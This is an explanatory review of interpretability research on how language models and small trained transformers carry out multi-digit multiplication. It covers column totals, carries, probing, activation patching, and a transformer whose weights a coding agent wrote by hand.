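# How large language models multiply: interpreting multiplication circuits in production models

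## Long multiplication and the search for a circuit

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything that comes before it. Such a model can often multiply two numbers correctly, although nobody programmed a multiplication procedure into it. Whatever procedure it uses is encoded in the billions of numerical parameters that were adjusted during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures from a network's internal activity. Arithmetic is a popular test case because, as Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) point out in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, every problem has a checkable answer and the failures are informative.

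To explain how a network multiplies, researchers need to find which parts pick out the digits, which parts combine them, and what happens to the carries. They have partial answers for small networks they trained themselves and for some openly released models. No published study appears to have traced a multi-digit multiplication through a production model (one that a company offers to the public). The closest evidence from inside such a model concerns addition.

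### The column method

Take 47 × 36 and work from the right. In the units column 7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4. The tens column holds two products, 4 × 6 = 24 and 7 × 3 = 21, and with the carried 4 they make 49: write 9, carry 4. In the hundreds column 4 × 3 = 12, plus 4 makes 16: write 6 and carry 1, which becomes the thousands digit. The answer is 1692. (Most schools teach this row by row and add the rows at the end. The arithmetic is the same.)

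A partial product is the product of one digit from each number, such as 7 × 3. The column sum adds up all the partial products that belong to one decimal place, here 42, 45 and 12. The column total is the column sum plus the carry coming in, here 42, 49 and 16. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, so that $a_i$ and $b_j$ are digits of the two factors. The general rule, which Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) set out in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, is then

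$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j,\qquad t_k=s_k+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=t_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\left\lfloor \frac{t_k}{10}\right\rfloor,$$

with $r_{-1}=0$. Here $s_k$ is the column sum, $t_k$ the column total, $c_k$ the digit of the answer and $r_k$ the carry that goes on to the next column. The column total is the thing to look for inside a network, since the digit and the carry both follow from it.

For two four-digit numbers the formulas give the following.

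| Column (0 = units) | Partial products in the column | Partial products that affect its digit | Largest possible carry coming in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 26 |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | 35 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| 6 | 1 | 16 | 18 |
| 7 | 0 | 16 | 9 |

When you add two numbers, the carry never exceeds 1, but in multiplication it gets large quickly. *Close enough?* (2026) gives an upper limit of 17 even for two-digit factors, and the carry reached 30 in the four-digit problems that Satariyan and colleagues used.

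The leading digit is one of the easiest to find, even though all sixteen partial products affect it, because a rough estimate is usually enough. For 4738 × 3651 = 17,298,438, rounding to 4700 × 3700 gives 17,390,000, which already has the first two digits right. The last digit needs only 8 × 1. Neither shortcut works for the middle digits. An estimate would need an error below one part in a thousand to determine the 9, and calculating the 8 next to it from the right takes ten partial products and three earlier carries.

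Measured accuracy is highest at the ends of the product and lowest in the middle. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024), two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time after training on products of three- to five-digit numbers, but the middle ones only about 10% of the time. Satariyan and colleagues' network also mastered the outer digits first and the two middle ones last. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports learning from both ends even when one factor has up to 40 digits and the other has one. Under ordinary training, Bai and colleagues' small transformers never learned the middle digits of a four-digit product.

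Writing the answer from left to right makes multiplication harder. A person working from the right knows every carry by the time they write the leading digit, but a language model writes that digit first, so it has to work out every carry that affects it before writing anything. In both 31 × 63 = 1953 and 32 × 63 = 2016, the hundreds column sums to 18 before carrying, but the tens column carries 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, which changes the leading digit. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models doing addition look only one digit ahead for a carry. That approach is fairly reliable when carries are 0 or 1, but presumably much less so in multiplication, where carries can be larger.

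Researchers often avoid the problem by training a network to write the answer backwards, units first. Carries then travel in the same direction as the writing, as *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) explains for addition. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) compared the two orders on five-digit numbers and found the reversed one better on about half of the answer's digits, which it attributes to easier carries. Bai and colleagues also put the units first, while Satariyan and colleagues kept the normal order. The choice matters when generalising to production models, which write numbers in the normal order and so face the harder version of the task.

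### What a transformer has to work with

These networks are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens and turn each token into a vector. A token can be a word, part of a word or a run of digits. Each vector is the initial value of the residual stream at its token's position. Every layer reads from this running total and adds to it.

Two kinds of component add to the vector at each position. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives the current position and each earlier one a weight, and adds a weighted blend of information from them to the current vector. The neurons of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a single number from the vector, called its activation, and adds a fixed pattern scaled by that number. The 7 of 47 and the 6 of 36 are at different positions, so attention has to bring them together before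 anything can combine them.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) writes the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, $\prod_i P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$. One run from input to next-token prediction is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass has a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the numbers are.

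The number of digits in a token varies between models. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, describe the tokenization of numbers in OpenAI's GPT-3 as inconsistent, so that 710 might be one token while 711 was not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one, two or three digits, whereas Google's PaLM and the first two generations of Llama used a separate token for each digit. Both conventions are still in use. According to Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Alibaba's Qwen models use single-digit tokens, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models use tokens of up to three digits.

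Three-digit tokens change the problem in a few ways, starting with alignment. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, and a token's place value depends on how many digits follow it. Commas force the grouping 8, 302 and 080 instead. Singh and Strouse found that commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on seven- to nine-digit additions from 75.6% to 97.8%. The models they tested date from March 2023, and the effect was already smaller in larger models.

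Another is the size of the basic facts. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) observes that right-aligned three-digit tokens amount to arithmetic in base 1000. The times table would then have a million entries instead of a hundred, if the network treated each token as indivisible. (For addition, at least, it seems not to: Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in models with three-digit tokens.)

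The same work by Baeumel and colleagues describes what a single forward pass must produce under each tokenization convention. For 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens must produce 578 in one pass, while a single-digit model needs to produce only the 5 and can leave the rest for later passes. By the same logic, a Llama 3.1 model multiplying 47 × 36 would write 169 and then 2, so its first pass already needs the carry from the units column to get the 9 right. A single-digit model writes 1, 6, 9 and 2 in four passes.

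### Three routes to an answer

A language model can produce a correct product in several ways. It can write the answer directly, without working or tools, in which case the entire multiplication must happen within the network's forward passes. It can write out partial products and sums as text, called chain of thought, so that each pass handles only a small step, such as 7 × 6, and reads earlier results from the text. Or it can give both numbers to a calculator or a short program and copy the result.

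Someone who sees only the final answer may be unable to tell whether the network computed it internally, used a tool, or relied on hidden working. Bai and colleagues note in a footnote that recent proprietary models that solve multi-digit multiplication may be using tools. A high score on a multiplication test is therefore weak evidence about the network's internals unless the tester has ruled out both tools and hidden working.

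When a model writes out its working, there is also less to discover inside the network. Satariyan and colleagues report that their small network reaches 100% accuracy on four-digit products after 13,000 training steps if it can write out its working, which in their view leaves "nothing left to find inside the network". That may be a little strong for large pretrained models. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had three open models write out the long multiplication of two-digit numbers. They changed a written partial product by up to 9, checked whether the model's next sum reflected the change, and trained a classifier on the results. By that measure, the working was coherent but the answer did not come from it in 23.6% of Qwen3-8B's cases and 15.8% of Gemma-2-9B's.

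Hong and colleagues call this direct recall. Their test supports the slightly weaker claim that the answer did not depend on the numbers on the page. That would also be true if the model had done the multiplication internally instead of recalling a stored fact.

### Candidate mechanisms

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) lists three ways a model might answer 36 + 59 directly: recalling a memorised table, following the longhand method from school, or using parallel paths, one of which estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit exactly. Anthropic found that the production model Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel paths for this sum. A model could also use any of these methods for multiplication, though the likelihood of each is different.

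A large model could well have memorized many products of two-digit numbers, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs. For four-digit numbers, there are 81 million. The best network of Satariyan and colleagues was trained on a million examples, at most about 1% of the possible problems, and still got 89% of held-out problems exactly right. Memorized four-digit products cannot explain that result, but a network could still recall single-digit facts like 7 × 6 = 42 and use them in a longer procedure.

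If a model multiplies digit by digit with carries, the residual stream should contain the partial products, column totals and carries for each digit before the model outputs that digit. Changing one of these values should change the answer as the formulas predict.

Combining a rough estimate with exact last digits works well when the estimate is tight. If one path places 47 × 36 between 1688 and 1697 and another gives a last digit of 2, only 1692 fits. For 4738 × 3651, the estimate would have to land within a window of ten for a product of about seventeen million. Computing more of the final digits exactly would allow a looser estimate. The last three digits of the product depend only on 738 × 651 = 480,438, so once the network has 438, the window grows to a thousand. But each extra digit brings in more partial products and larger carries, so a network that extended this method far enough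 would end up doing the column algorithm.

This also means that the pattern described above, correct ends and a wrong middle, does not distinguish between the candidates, because a half-learned column algorithm would fail in the same place as a good estimate combined with a correct last digit. However, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that pretrained models working without written steps often get the first digit of a product right and miss the last, even though the last needs only one entry of the times table. When they supplied all the correct earlier digits of a five-digit by five-digit product, Llama 2-13B's confidence in the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43. So a model can fail to make reliable use of the information needed for an easy digit even when that information is in the prompt.

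### Probes, patching and circuits

To choose between the candidates, researchers have to look at activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small model (often a single linear formula) that they train to predict some quantity from the network's internal state. Bai and colleagues trained one vector per answer digit so that its product with the network's hidden state would equal the column total. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes on three-digit additions such as 652 + 185 to predict two separate targets, the digit the model was about to write and the correct digit.

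If a probe succeeds on new problems, the information is present in a form that is easy to read. But the probe isn't part of the network, and later layers may not use the information it picks up. The residual stream also contains the input digits, and bigger digits tend to produce bigger column totals, so a linear formula could recover part of the total from a network that never computes it. Bai and colleagues tested for this by running the same probe on a network that had failed to learn multiplication, and the errors were much larger. That reduces the concern, but it doesn't show whether the successful network uses the total.

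Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on two problems, copies an activation from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes as expected. Baeumel and colleagues give an example from addition, with 347 + 231 = 578 as the base problem and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source. They copied only the activations of the neurons they had linked to the units digit from the source run into the base run. The model then answered 573, which has the source's units digit and the base's other digits.

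Probing and patching can give different results. In the multiplication network of Satariyan and colleagues, the state at the position that predicts a digit encodes the incoming carry. For three of the columns, however, replacing that state before the last layer shifted the digit only some of the time, apparently because the network still held the carry at a neighbouring position. A probe alone would not have distinguished these columns from the others.

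A circuit is a subset of the network's components and their connections that accounts for one behaviour. For multiplication, it would have to include the attention heads that fetch each pair of digits, the components that form and add the partial products, and the route a carry takes from one column to the next. Satariyan and colleagues have located the carry at several depths in their network, but they do not yet have a circuit because they have not identified the attention heads that relay it.

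## Small transformers trained to multiply

To follow a multiplication from input to answer, researchers usually train a small transformer only to multiply. They can choose every training problem, read every activation, and retrain the same network with one thing changed. Accuracy on four- and five-digit products has ranged from under 1% to 100%, often because of seemingly minor changes to the training. Comparing the failed networks with the successful ones helps show what the failed ones lack.

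### Multiplying by a single digit

*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* started with an easier task, multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit, and a one-layer transformer. The paper splits the work for each answer digit into subtasks: multiply two digits, find the carry from the column to the right, add it, and pass on a further carry if the addition produces one. During training, errors fell in roughly that order, first on digit products without a carry and last on cases where one carry sets off another, such as 47134 × 9 = 424206. Errors on these last cases stayed noisy.

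In a network with three attention heads, each head took on a different role. When the network wrote the answer in the normal order, the heads moved along the long number from left to right, together covering three neighbouring digits at a time, though a cascade of carries can span four or more. When the network wrote the units digit first, one head attended mainly to the answer digits already written, and accuracy rose from 89.8% to 99.3%.

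Two years later, the same group returned to this network in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over the whole dataset, which removes what the head contributes to the particular problem. Without head 2, the loss on digit products rose from zero to 5.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.4% for the correct digit. Removing either of the other heads raised this loss to at most 0.6. Carries depended in the same way on head 0, and cascades on head 1. Networks trained with other random seeds or on 10- and 15-digit numbers had similar attention patterns.

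Each head is necessary for a particular subtask, but it may not perform that subtask itself. A head that only fetched the right digit for the MLP would be just as necessary. Qiu and colleagues take the order of learning, with easy subtasks before hard ones, as a sign that transformers learn arithmetic somewhat as people do. But any learner would probably follow the same order, since it can't reliably add a carry before it can compute one.

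This arrangement fails once the multiplier has a second non-zero digit. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, the accuracy of the one-layer network that wrote the units digit first fell from 99.3% to 8.1% when the multiplier grew from one digit to two. With a multiplier such as 70003, the two rows of the long multiplication overlap only in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns. The network got those two digits right 34% and 43% of the time, and every other digit at least 96% of the time. It could multiply digits and handle simple carries, but it failed where it had to add one row to another.

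Tiny transformers can fail at the same point even when they write out their working. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows a network's working for 983 × 43. The network got all six partial products right, including their trailing zeros, but summed them to 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required it to sum as many as nine numbers in one step, and it scored 0.0% on multi-digit products.

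*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* eventually got a small transformer to multiply two five-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. A deeper network that wrote the units digit first reached only 8.7% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.9% when the training data also included a larger share of simple problems, in which the multiplier has a single non-zero digit, but fell when there were too many of them.

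In the 2026 sequel, Qiu and colleagues report 99.9% accuracy for added depth and reversed digits, without mentioning simple problems, and 79.1% for added depth alone. Both figures are identical to the 2024 twelve-layer results, which appear to have included the simple problems. The papers also give different training lengths, 2,000 and 5,000 batches of 64. The 2026 figures are therefore weak evidence that the simple problems were unnecessary.

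### Removing the written steps

Implicit chain of thought trains a network to calculate without writing out its working. The network sees the complete working at first. Training then gradually removes the steps, starting from the beginning, so the network has to do more and more of the calculation internally. Yuntian Deng and colleagues developed the method in 2023 and 2024. Deng is also a coauthor of the paper by Bai and colleagues, who used the method to produce a network worth analyzing.

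All numbers in their data have their digits reversed, the factors as well as the answer. For 8331 × 5015 the network sees the following. (The printed example has lost a digit in two of the rows, which the table restores.)

| Step | Normal notation | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 8331 × 5015 | 1338 * 5105 |
| 8331 × 5 | 41655 | 55614 |
| 8331 × 10 | 083310 | 013380 |
| Running sum | 124965 | 569421 |
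| 8331 × 0 hundreds | 0000000 | 0000000 |
| Running sum | 0124965 | 5694210 |
| 8331 × 5000 | 41655000 | 00055614 |
| Answer | 41779965 | 56997714 |

The network trained on 80,800 problems. After each pass over them, the training removed eight more tokens of intermediate working, until only the problem and the answer remained. The network converged after 13 passes and got all 1,000 test problems right. It has two layers with four heads each, the smallest design for which the method worked. Multiplying two four-digit numbers was the simplest task on which ordinary training failed.

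Ordinary training used the same network and the same problems, but no intermediate steps at any stage. The network got about 1% of products entirely right, and a twelve-layer network with eight heads per layer did no better. The small network's accuracy was just as low on the training problems, so it hadn't memorized them. Yet about 81% of individual digits were correct, or six or seven of the eight digits in a typical product.

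The model got the units, tens and leading digits right almost at once, and then the hundreds digit. It never became reliable on the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit, although by then they were the only remaining source of error. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled into a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters improves the model, and that the model lacked the links between the middle digits and the inputs they depend on.

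The order in which the networks write the digits probably doesn't explain why they learn the digits at the ends of the answer first. Satariyan and colleagues' networks write the leading digit first and show the same pattern, and *Shattered Compositionality* still found the pattern when the answer's digits were shuffled in blocks.

### How the two-layer network collects its digit pairs

In the earlier example, 4738 × 3651 = 17,298,438, the network reads the reversed input 8374 * 1563 and writes the reversed product 83489271. The third digit it writes, 4, is the hundreds digit. The products in the hundreds column are 7 × 1, 3 × 5 and 8 × 6, which sum to 70, and the carry of 4 from the tens column brings the total to 74.

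Bai and colleagues averaged the attention patterns over 1,000 test problems. At the positions described here, each first-layer head concentrates on a pair of digits, one from each factor. At the 1 of 3651, first-layer heads attend to the 7 and the 1. At the 6, one head attends to the 3 and the 5, and another to the 8 and the 6. These are the three pairs in the hundreds column. Later, at the first answer digit, one head attends to the 3 and the 1 and another to the 8 and the 5, the two pairs in the tens column.

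When the network produces the hundreds digit, two heads in the second layer attend to those same positions, along with a few others. Information about the digit pairs is already stored there, so the network can reach five of the six relevant pairs in two steps. The sixth is 8 × 1, from the units column. Bai and colleagues suggest a couple of ways the network might get it and note that it has little effect on this digit. They describe the arrangement as a tree in which the first layer caches partial products and the second retrieves them. Readers can reconstruct similar trees for the other answer digits from the paper's attention maps.

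The tree goes column by column, whereas the written working in the training data went row by row, so the network apparently didn't just learn to do the same steps without writing them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) found something comparable on a different task, simulating simple machines that change state with each symbol they read. Gradually removing the written steps worked even with a one-layer transformer, which can't perform 15 or more steps in sequence. The paper attributes this to the steps being spread across the network's width instead of its depth.

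Besides the attention maps, Bai and colleagues measured which input digits affect which answer digits. They swapped one digit of a factor at random and recorded the change in the logit of each answer digit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability):

$$\Delta_{t,k}=\text{logit}_{c_k}(\text{original})-\text{logit}_{c_k}(\text{swapped}),$$

where $t$ is the position of the swapped digit and $k$ the answer digit. They used 1,000 problems for each combination. In the successful network the influences follow the structure of long multiplication. In the failed network, links from early input digits to the middle of the answer are missing.

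Any network that gets every product right has to respond when a change in the input changes the correct answer, so the result for the successful network does little to identify its method. The measurement is more informative about the failed network, because it shows where the links are missing.

Bai and colleagues probed for the column total in the second layer, after the attention heads and before the MLP. If a total such as 74 is already there, the last MLP only has to turn it into a 4. The network must then have formed its partial products earlier, and it has used only one MLP by that point.

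### From a pair of digits to a product

When a head gives a share $\alpha$ of its attention to one digit and the rest to another, its output is

$$\alpha A_i+(1-\alpha)B_j,$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the vectors into which the head converts the two digits. The set of all such outputs is a Minkowski sum, which means every sum of one element from the first set and one from the second. Bai and colleagues plotted the outputs in three dimensions and found clusters, one for each value of the first digit. Inside each cluster, the values of the second digit form a smaller copy of the overall shape.

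Any head that divides its attention in fixed proportions between two tokens would produce these plots, so a network trained to add digits could produce them too.

More importantly, a weighted sum of two digit vectors is not yet a product. Suppose a quantity $F(a,b)$ is some function of $a$ plus some function of $b$. Then

$$F(1,1)-F(1,2)-F(2,1)+F(2,2)=0,$$

but for the products the same expression gives 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1. No linear readout of the head's output can therefore equal the product for every pair of digits. The sum can still identify the pair, provided that different pairs have different sums. (It does no harm if 3, 7 and 7, 3 coincide, since their product is the same.) Something nonlinear then has to convert "a 7 and a 6" into 42.

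*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer trained on modular multiplication, where the answer is the remainder of the product after division by a fixed number. In that model, attention brings the operands together and the MLP does the nonlinear step. Bai and colleagues' network may well work the same way, with its first layer's MLP doing the nonlinear step, but they don't analyse that MLP.

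The evidence supports the claim that the network brings the right pairs of digits together in places from which it later retrieves them. It could be storing the product of each pair there, or only the identity of the two digits. The University of Chicago's plain-language account of the work, *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, makes the stronger claim that the early layers compute the products and store them. The paper's abstract makes much the same claim about the attention heads.

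Bai and colleagues also studied how the network represents digits by fitting six functions of the digit $n$: a constant, a sine and cosine with period 10, a sine and cosine with period 5, and a term that is +1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. The median $R^2$, the share of variance that the fit explains, was 0.84 for the input embeddings, 0.95 for the output weights of the last MLP and 0.99 for the final hidden state.

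Fitting six functions to ten random numbers would give an expected $R^2$ of 5/9, or about 0.56, so 0.84 is a moderate result and 0.99 a strong one. The paper also reports a perfect fit after adding the remaining frequencies, but the resulting ten functions can fit any ten numbers exactly.

In the final hidden state, these terms arrange the digits as a pentagonal prism. One direction separates even digits from odd ones. In the other two, the even digits form a pentagon in the order 0, 4, 8, 2, 6, and the odd digits form a matching one in the order 5, 9, 3, 7, 1. It's an efficient code for a last digit, which is fixed once you know whether the number is even and what remains after dividing it by 5. (Researchers have found related codes in pretrained models.)

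However, the prism shows how the network represents the 4 it is about to write, and reveals little about how the network arrived at 74. The network with ordinary training has no visible prism at the hundreds digit, even though its learning curves show that it eventually masters that digit. So the prism probably isn't needed to get the digit right.

The evidence does not include activation patching, though a direct test would be easy to set up. One could run the network on 4738 × 3651 and, at the position of the 6, replace the state after the first layer with the state from 4748 × 3651. If the pair 3 and 5 is stored there, it becomes 4 and 5, the column total rises from 74 to 79, and the network should write a 9 in place of the 4. If it still wrote 4, it would have to be getting that pair from somewhere else.

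### Adding the column total to the training

The nearest thing to an intervention in the study is a change to the training. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the column total at each answer digit, alongside the usual training on the next token. With $t_i$ for the column total and $z_i^h$ for the prediction from head $h$, the loss is

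$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=0}^{7}\left(z_i^h-t_i\right)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the addition. The two-layer network then reached 99% without ever seeing written working. (The introduction calls this perfect accuracy.) It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards, finishing with the hundred-thousands digit.

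This is good evidence that the failed network failed because it lacked the column total, or at least that supplying the total is enough. It's weaker evidence about what other networks do, since the researchers supplied the total themselves.

The new network, which has the same architecture but was trained on the same task in a different way, also learned a somewhat different mechanism. It has a similar tree of digit pairs, but one of its second-layer heads attends to all the digits it needs at once.

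### Spaces between the digits

Satariyan and colleagues got a small transformer to calculate most products correctly by changing only the format of the problems. The network has six layers with four heads each and about 4.8 million parameters. They trained it on answers alone and padded all numbers with zeros. With a space token between the digits, 47 × 36 becomes 0 0 4 7 * 0 0 3 6 = 0 0 0 0 1 6 9 2. In three training runs with this format, the network got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right, compared with 1% without the spaces.

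They ran the version without spaces only once. Bad luck seems an unlikely explanation for the gap, which is much bigger than the spread among the other three runs, and the learning curves suggest that this run lasted twice as long. Still, a few repeats would have settled whether luck was the cause.

Satariyan and colleagues' explanation is that without spaces, the position of one answer digit has to represent that digit and also compute the next, because a transformer predicts each token from the position before it. With spaces, the position just before each digit only has to compute that digit. This is plausible, but spaces also nearly double the number of positions at which the network can compute, and they may make it easier to line up the columns. The paper proposes distinguishing these explanations by putting spaces only in the factors or only in the answer, or by using a different filler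 token.

Here are the main results on full multi-digit products side by side.

| Study | Digits | Layers | Answer order | Added to plain training on answers | Products correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 4 × 4 | 2 | Units first | Nothing | Under 1% |
| Bai and colleagues | 4 × 4 | 12 | Units first | Nothing | About 1% |
| Bai and colleagues | 4 × 4 | 2 | Units first | Implicit chain of thought | 100% |
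| Bai and colleagues | 4 × 4 | 2 | Units first | Column total in the loss | 99% |
| *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* | 5 × 5 | Several | Units first | Nothing | 8.7% |
| *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* | 5 × 5 | Several | Units first | More simple problems | 99.9% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 4 × 4 | 6 | Leading digit first | Nothing | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 4 × 4 | 6 | Leading digit first | Spaces between digits | 78–89% |

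Bai and colleagues conclude from the failure of their twelve-layer network that scaling doesn't help, which holds for their format and their 80,800 training problems. But the networks trained with simple problems or with spaces learned most or all of the task from problems and answers alone, so next-token training can find a solution when the data makes it easier. Depth also mattered a lot in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*. In the comparison that seems to include simple problems, networks that wrote the units first reached 0% accuracy with one layer, 33.6% with two and 97.4% with four.

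### A carry on a ring

Satariyan and colleagues also looked for carries at the spaces, plotting the residual stream at the space before each answer digit. For the thousands digit, the points halfway through the network lie on a ring, and their angle follows the carry coming into the column, from 0 to 30. By the last layer the ring is gone and the points group by answer digit.

Problems with many carries fill more of the ring than problems with few, but only because their carry values are more varied, as the paper acknowledges. All the plots come from one of the three training runs.

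To test whether the network uses this state, they paired problems that had the same sum in the thousands column (or, in a few cases, the closest available) but different incoming carries, 10 in the target and 5 in the source. If the column sum is 62, for example, the target's total is 72 and its digit is 2, but with the source's carry the total would be 67 and the digit 7. They copied the state at the space before the thousands digit from the source run into the target run, after one layer at a time, and counted how often the target's digit changed to the one the source's carry would give.

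The six layers, called blocks, are numbered from 0 to 5. The digit changed as predicted in 46% of cases after block 2, 67% after block 3 and 84% after block 4. The result after block 5 is uninformative, because the state at this position then determines the output by itself. Other positions had almost no effect after blocks 2 to 4, and no position had an effect above 11% after block 0 or block 1.

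The matching was essential. In a test on the ten-thousands digit with all layers patched, copying an average source state instead of a matched one lowered the success rate from 85–95% to about 10%.

They also varied the difference between the two carries. For the thousands digit, the answer shifted by the right amount in 95–100% of cases. This test replaced the state at every block up to 4, which should have the same effect as replacing it after block 4 alone, so it's odd that the figure is higher than 84%. It is an average over two training runs, and the paper gives no other explanation for the gap.

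This is stronger evidence than anything available for Bai and colleagues' network, but it doesn't show whether the patch works by transferring the carry or the column total, because the source and target have the same column sum. Satariyan and colleagues point out that pairs with different column sums would separate the two. Suppose the target's column sum is 62, and the source has a column sum of 63 and a carry of 5, for a total of 68. Copying only the carry into the target would give 62 + 5 = 67 and an output digit of 7, while copying the total would give an 8. For now, the ring is the best argument that the state holds the carry, since column totals also vary for other reasons and wouldn't match the carry so closely.

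The carry's path is less direct in the middle of the number. Patching the space before the ten-thousands digit had no effect on that digit up to block 3. After blocks 2 and 3, the carry was at the space before the hundred-thousands digit, where patching worked in 36–39% of cases. The network writes the hundred-thousands digit first, and that digit also depends on this carry, so it makes sense that the carry would appear there. By block 4, some of the effect had moved to the space before the ten-thousands digit, where patching worked in 15% of cases.

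Patching the space before the leading digit transferred the source's digit in 100% of cases as early as block 1, in all three training runs. If the network worked through the columns from right to left, this digit should be ready last, because it is just the final carry. The network seems to compute it before finishing the middle carries, perhaps by roughly estimating the product's size. The ring may therefore belong to one part of a mixed method.

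Satariyan and colleagues contrast their carry mechanism with the heuristic neurons that others have found in pretrained models, and suggest that ordinary training data never required those models to track carries systematically. Their explanation of their own network is also incomplete, since they haven't said which heads collect the digit pairs. Bai and colleagues mapped the digit pairs but did no patching. The two accounts may not describe the same circuit, because the networks differ in depth, digit order and training.

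### A multiplier without training

A network that fails to learn multiplication may still be capable of it. Bai and colleagues' two-layer design failed with one kind of training and reached 100% accuracy with another. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had a coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5 write a transformer's weights directly as code, with training of any kind forbidden. The agent revised the code over dozens of attempts, receiving the transformer's accuracy on 200 problems after each one. A second agent checked afterwards for violations of the training ban.

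On products of two five-digit numbers, both runs reached 100% on 2,000 problems that the agent had never seen. The network that Mehta and colleagues describe has two attention layers and no MLP at all, so the multiplying has to happen inside the attention weights. An attention weight is proportional to the exponential of a score. For a digit $b$ of the second factor, the agent set the score of each digit $a_i$ of the first factor $A$ to the logarithm of $b\cdot 10^i$. The weighted sum is then proportional to

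$$\sum_i e^{\log(b\cdot 10^i)}\,a_i=b\sum_i a_i\,10^i=bA.$$

A slide rule also multiplies numbers by adding their logarithms. Attention weights always sum to 1, which would normally make the result wrong. The agent avoided this by giving the multiplication sign a very large score and a value of zero, so that it receives nearly all the attention and adds nothing. A fixed factor then scales the result back up.

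The second layer adds the five results, each scaled by its place value, to get the whole product as a single number. It then subtracts the value of the digits already written to find the next one, as in long division. After the model writes the 17 in 17,298,438, the remainder is 298,438 and the next digit is 2.

This network contains no column sums or carries, so a probe or patch designed to find them could find nothing in a transformer that multiplies perfectly. The network also shows that attention can multiply without an MLP if the attention weights depend on the digits, a possibility that the formula with a fixed $\alpha$ leaves out.

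Mehta and colleagues had another session of Opus 5.5 describe the multiplier in 190 words. New sessions then built working multipliers from that description alone. Nothing published about the trained networks comes close to making it possible to rebuild them this way.

Training probably wouldn't find this solution. The network stores integers of up to ten digits in a single number and relies on scores so extreme that it needs 64-bit arithmetic. It breaks at 32 bits, and language models usually run at 16 or fewer. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) reports a similar problem in a pretrained model with exact arithmetic circuits built into it. At 32 bits the model correctly gave 4262 × 59 as 251,458, but in a 16-bit test it answered 251,448. A network that learns to multiply at low precision presumably has to keep its intermediate values small or spread them over many activations, which is one reason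 to keep looking for digits and carries inside it.

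## Neuron-level experiments on open language models

Llama 3 and similar open models learned arithmetic mostly from ordinary text, without anyone choosing the problems or the format. This makes them a better guide to production models than the small transformers. Their developers have also published the parameters, so researchers can read and change every activation. But even a model with eight billion parameters is too big to analyse whole, so the experiments begin by finding which parts matter for arithmetic.

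### Where the two numbers meet

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, made an early search for the parts of a model that do arithmetic, using questions such as "What is the product of 11 and 17?" They replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time with its output on a question with different numbers, and measured how far the answer shifted. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the largest shifts came from the first MLP at the positions of the two numbers and, at the last position, from attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. This suggests that attention carries the numbers to the end of the question, where the MLPs compute the answer.

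A swap like this changes both the numbers and the answer, so the late MLPs might only have been carrying the numbers. To check, Stolfo and colleagues also paired questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. So the late MLPs seem to add information about the result. But these figures pool all four operations, so they don't show whether multiplication works the same way.

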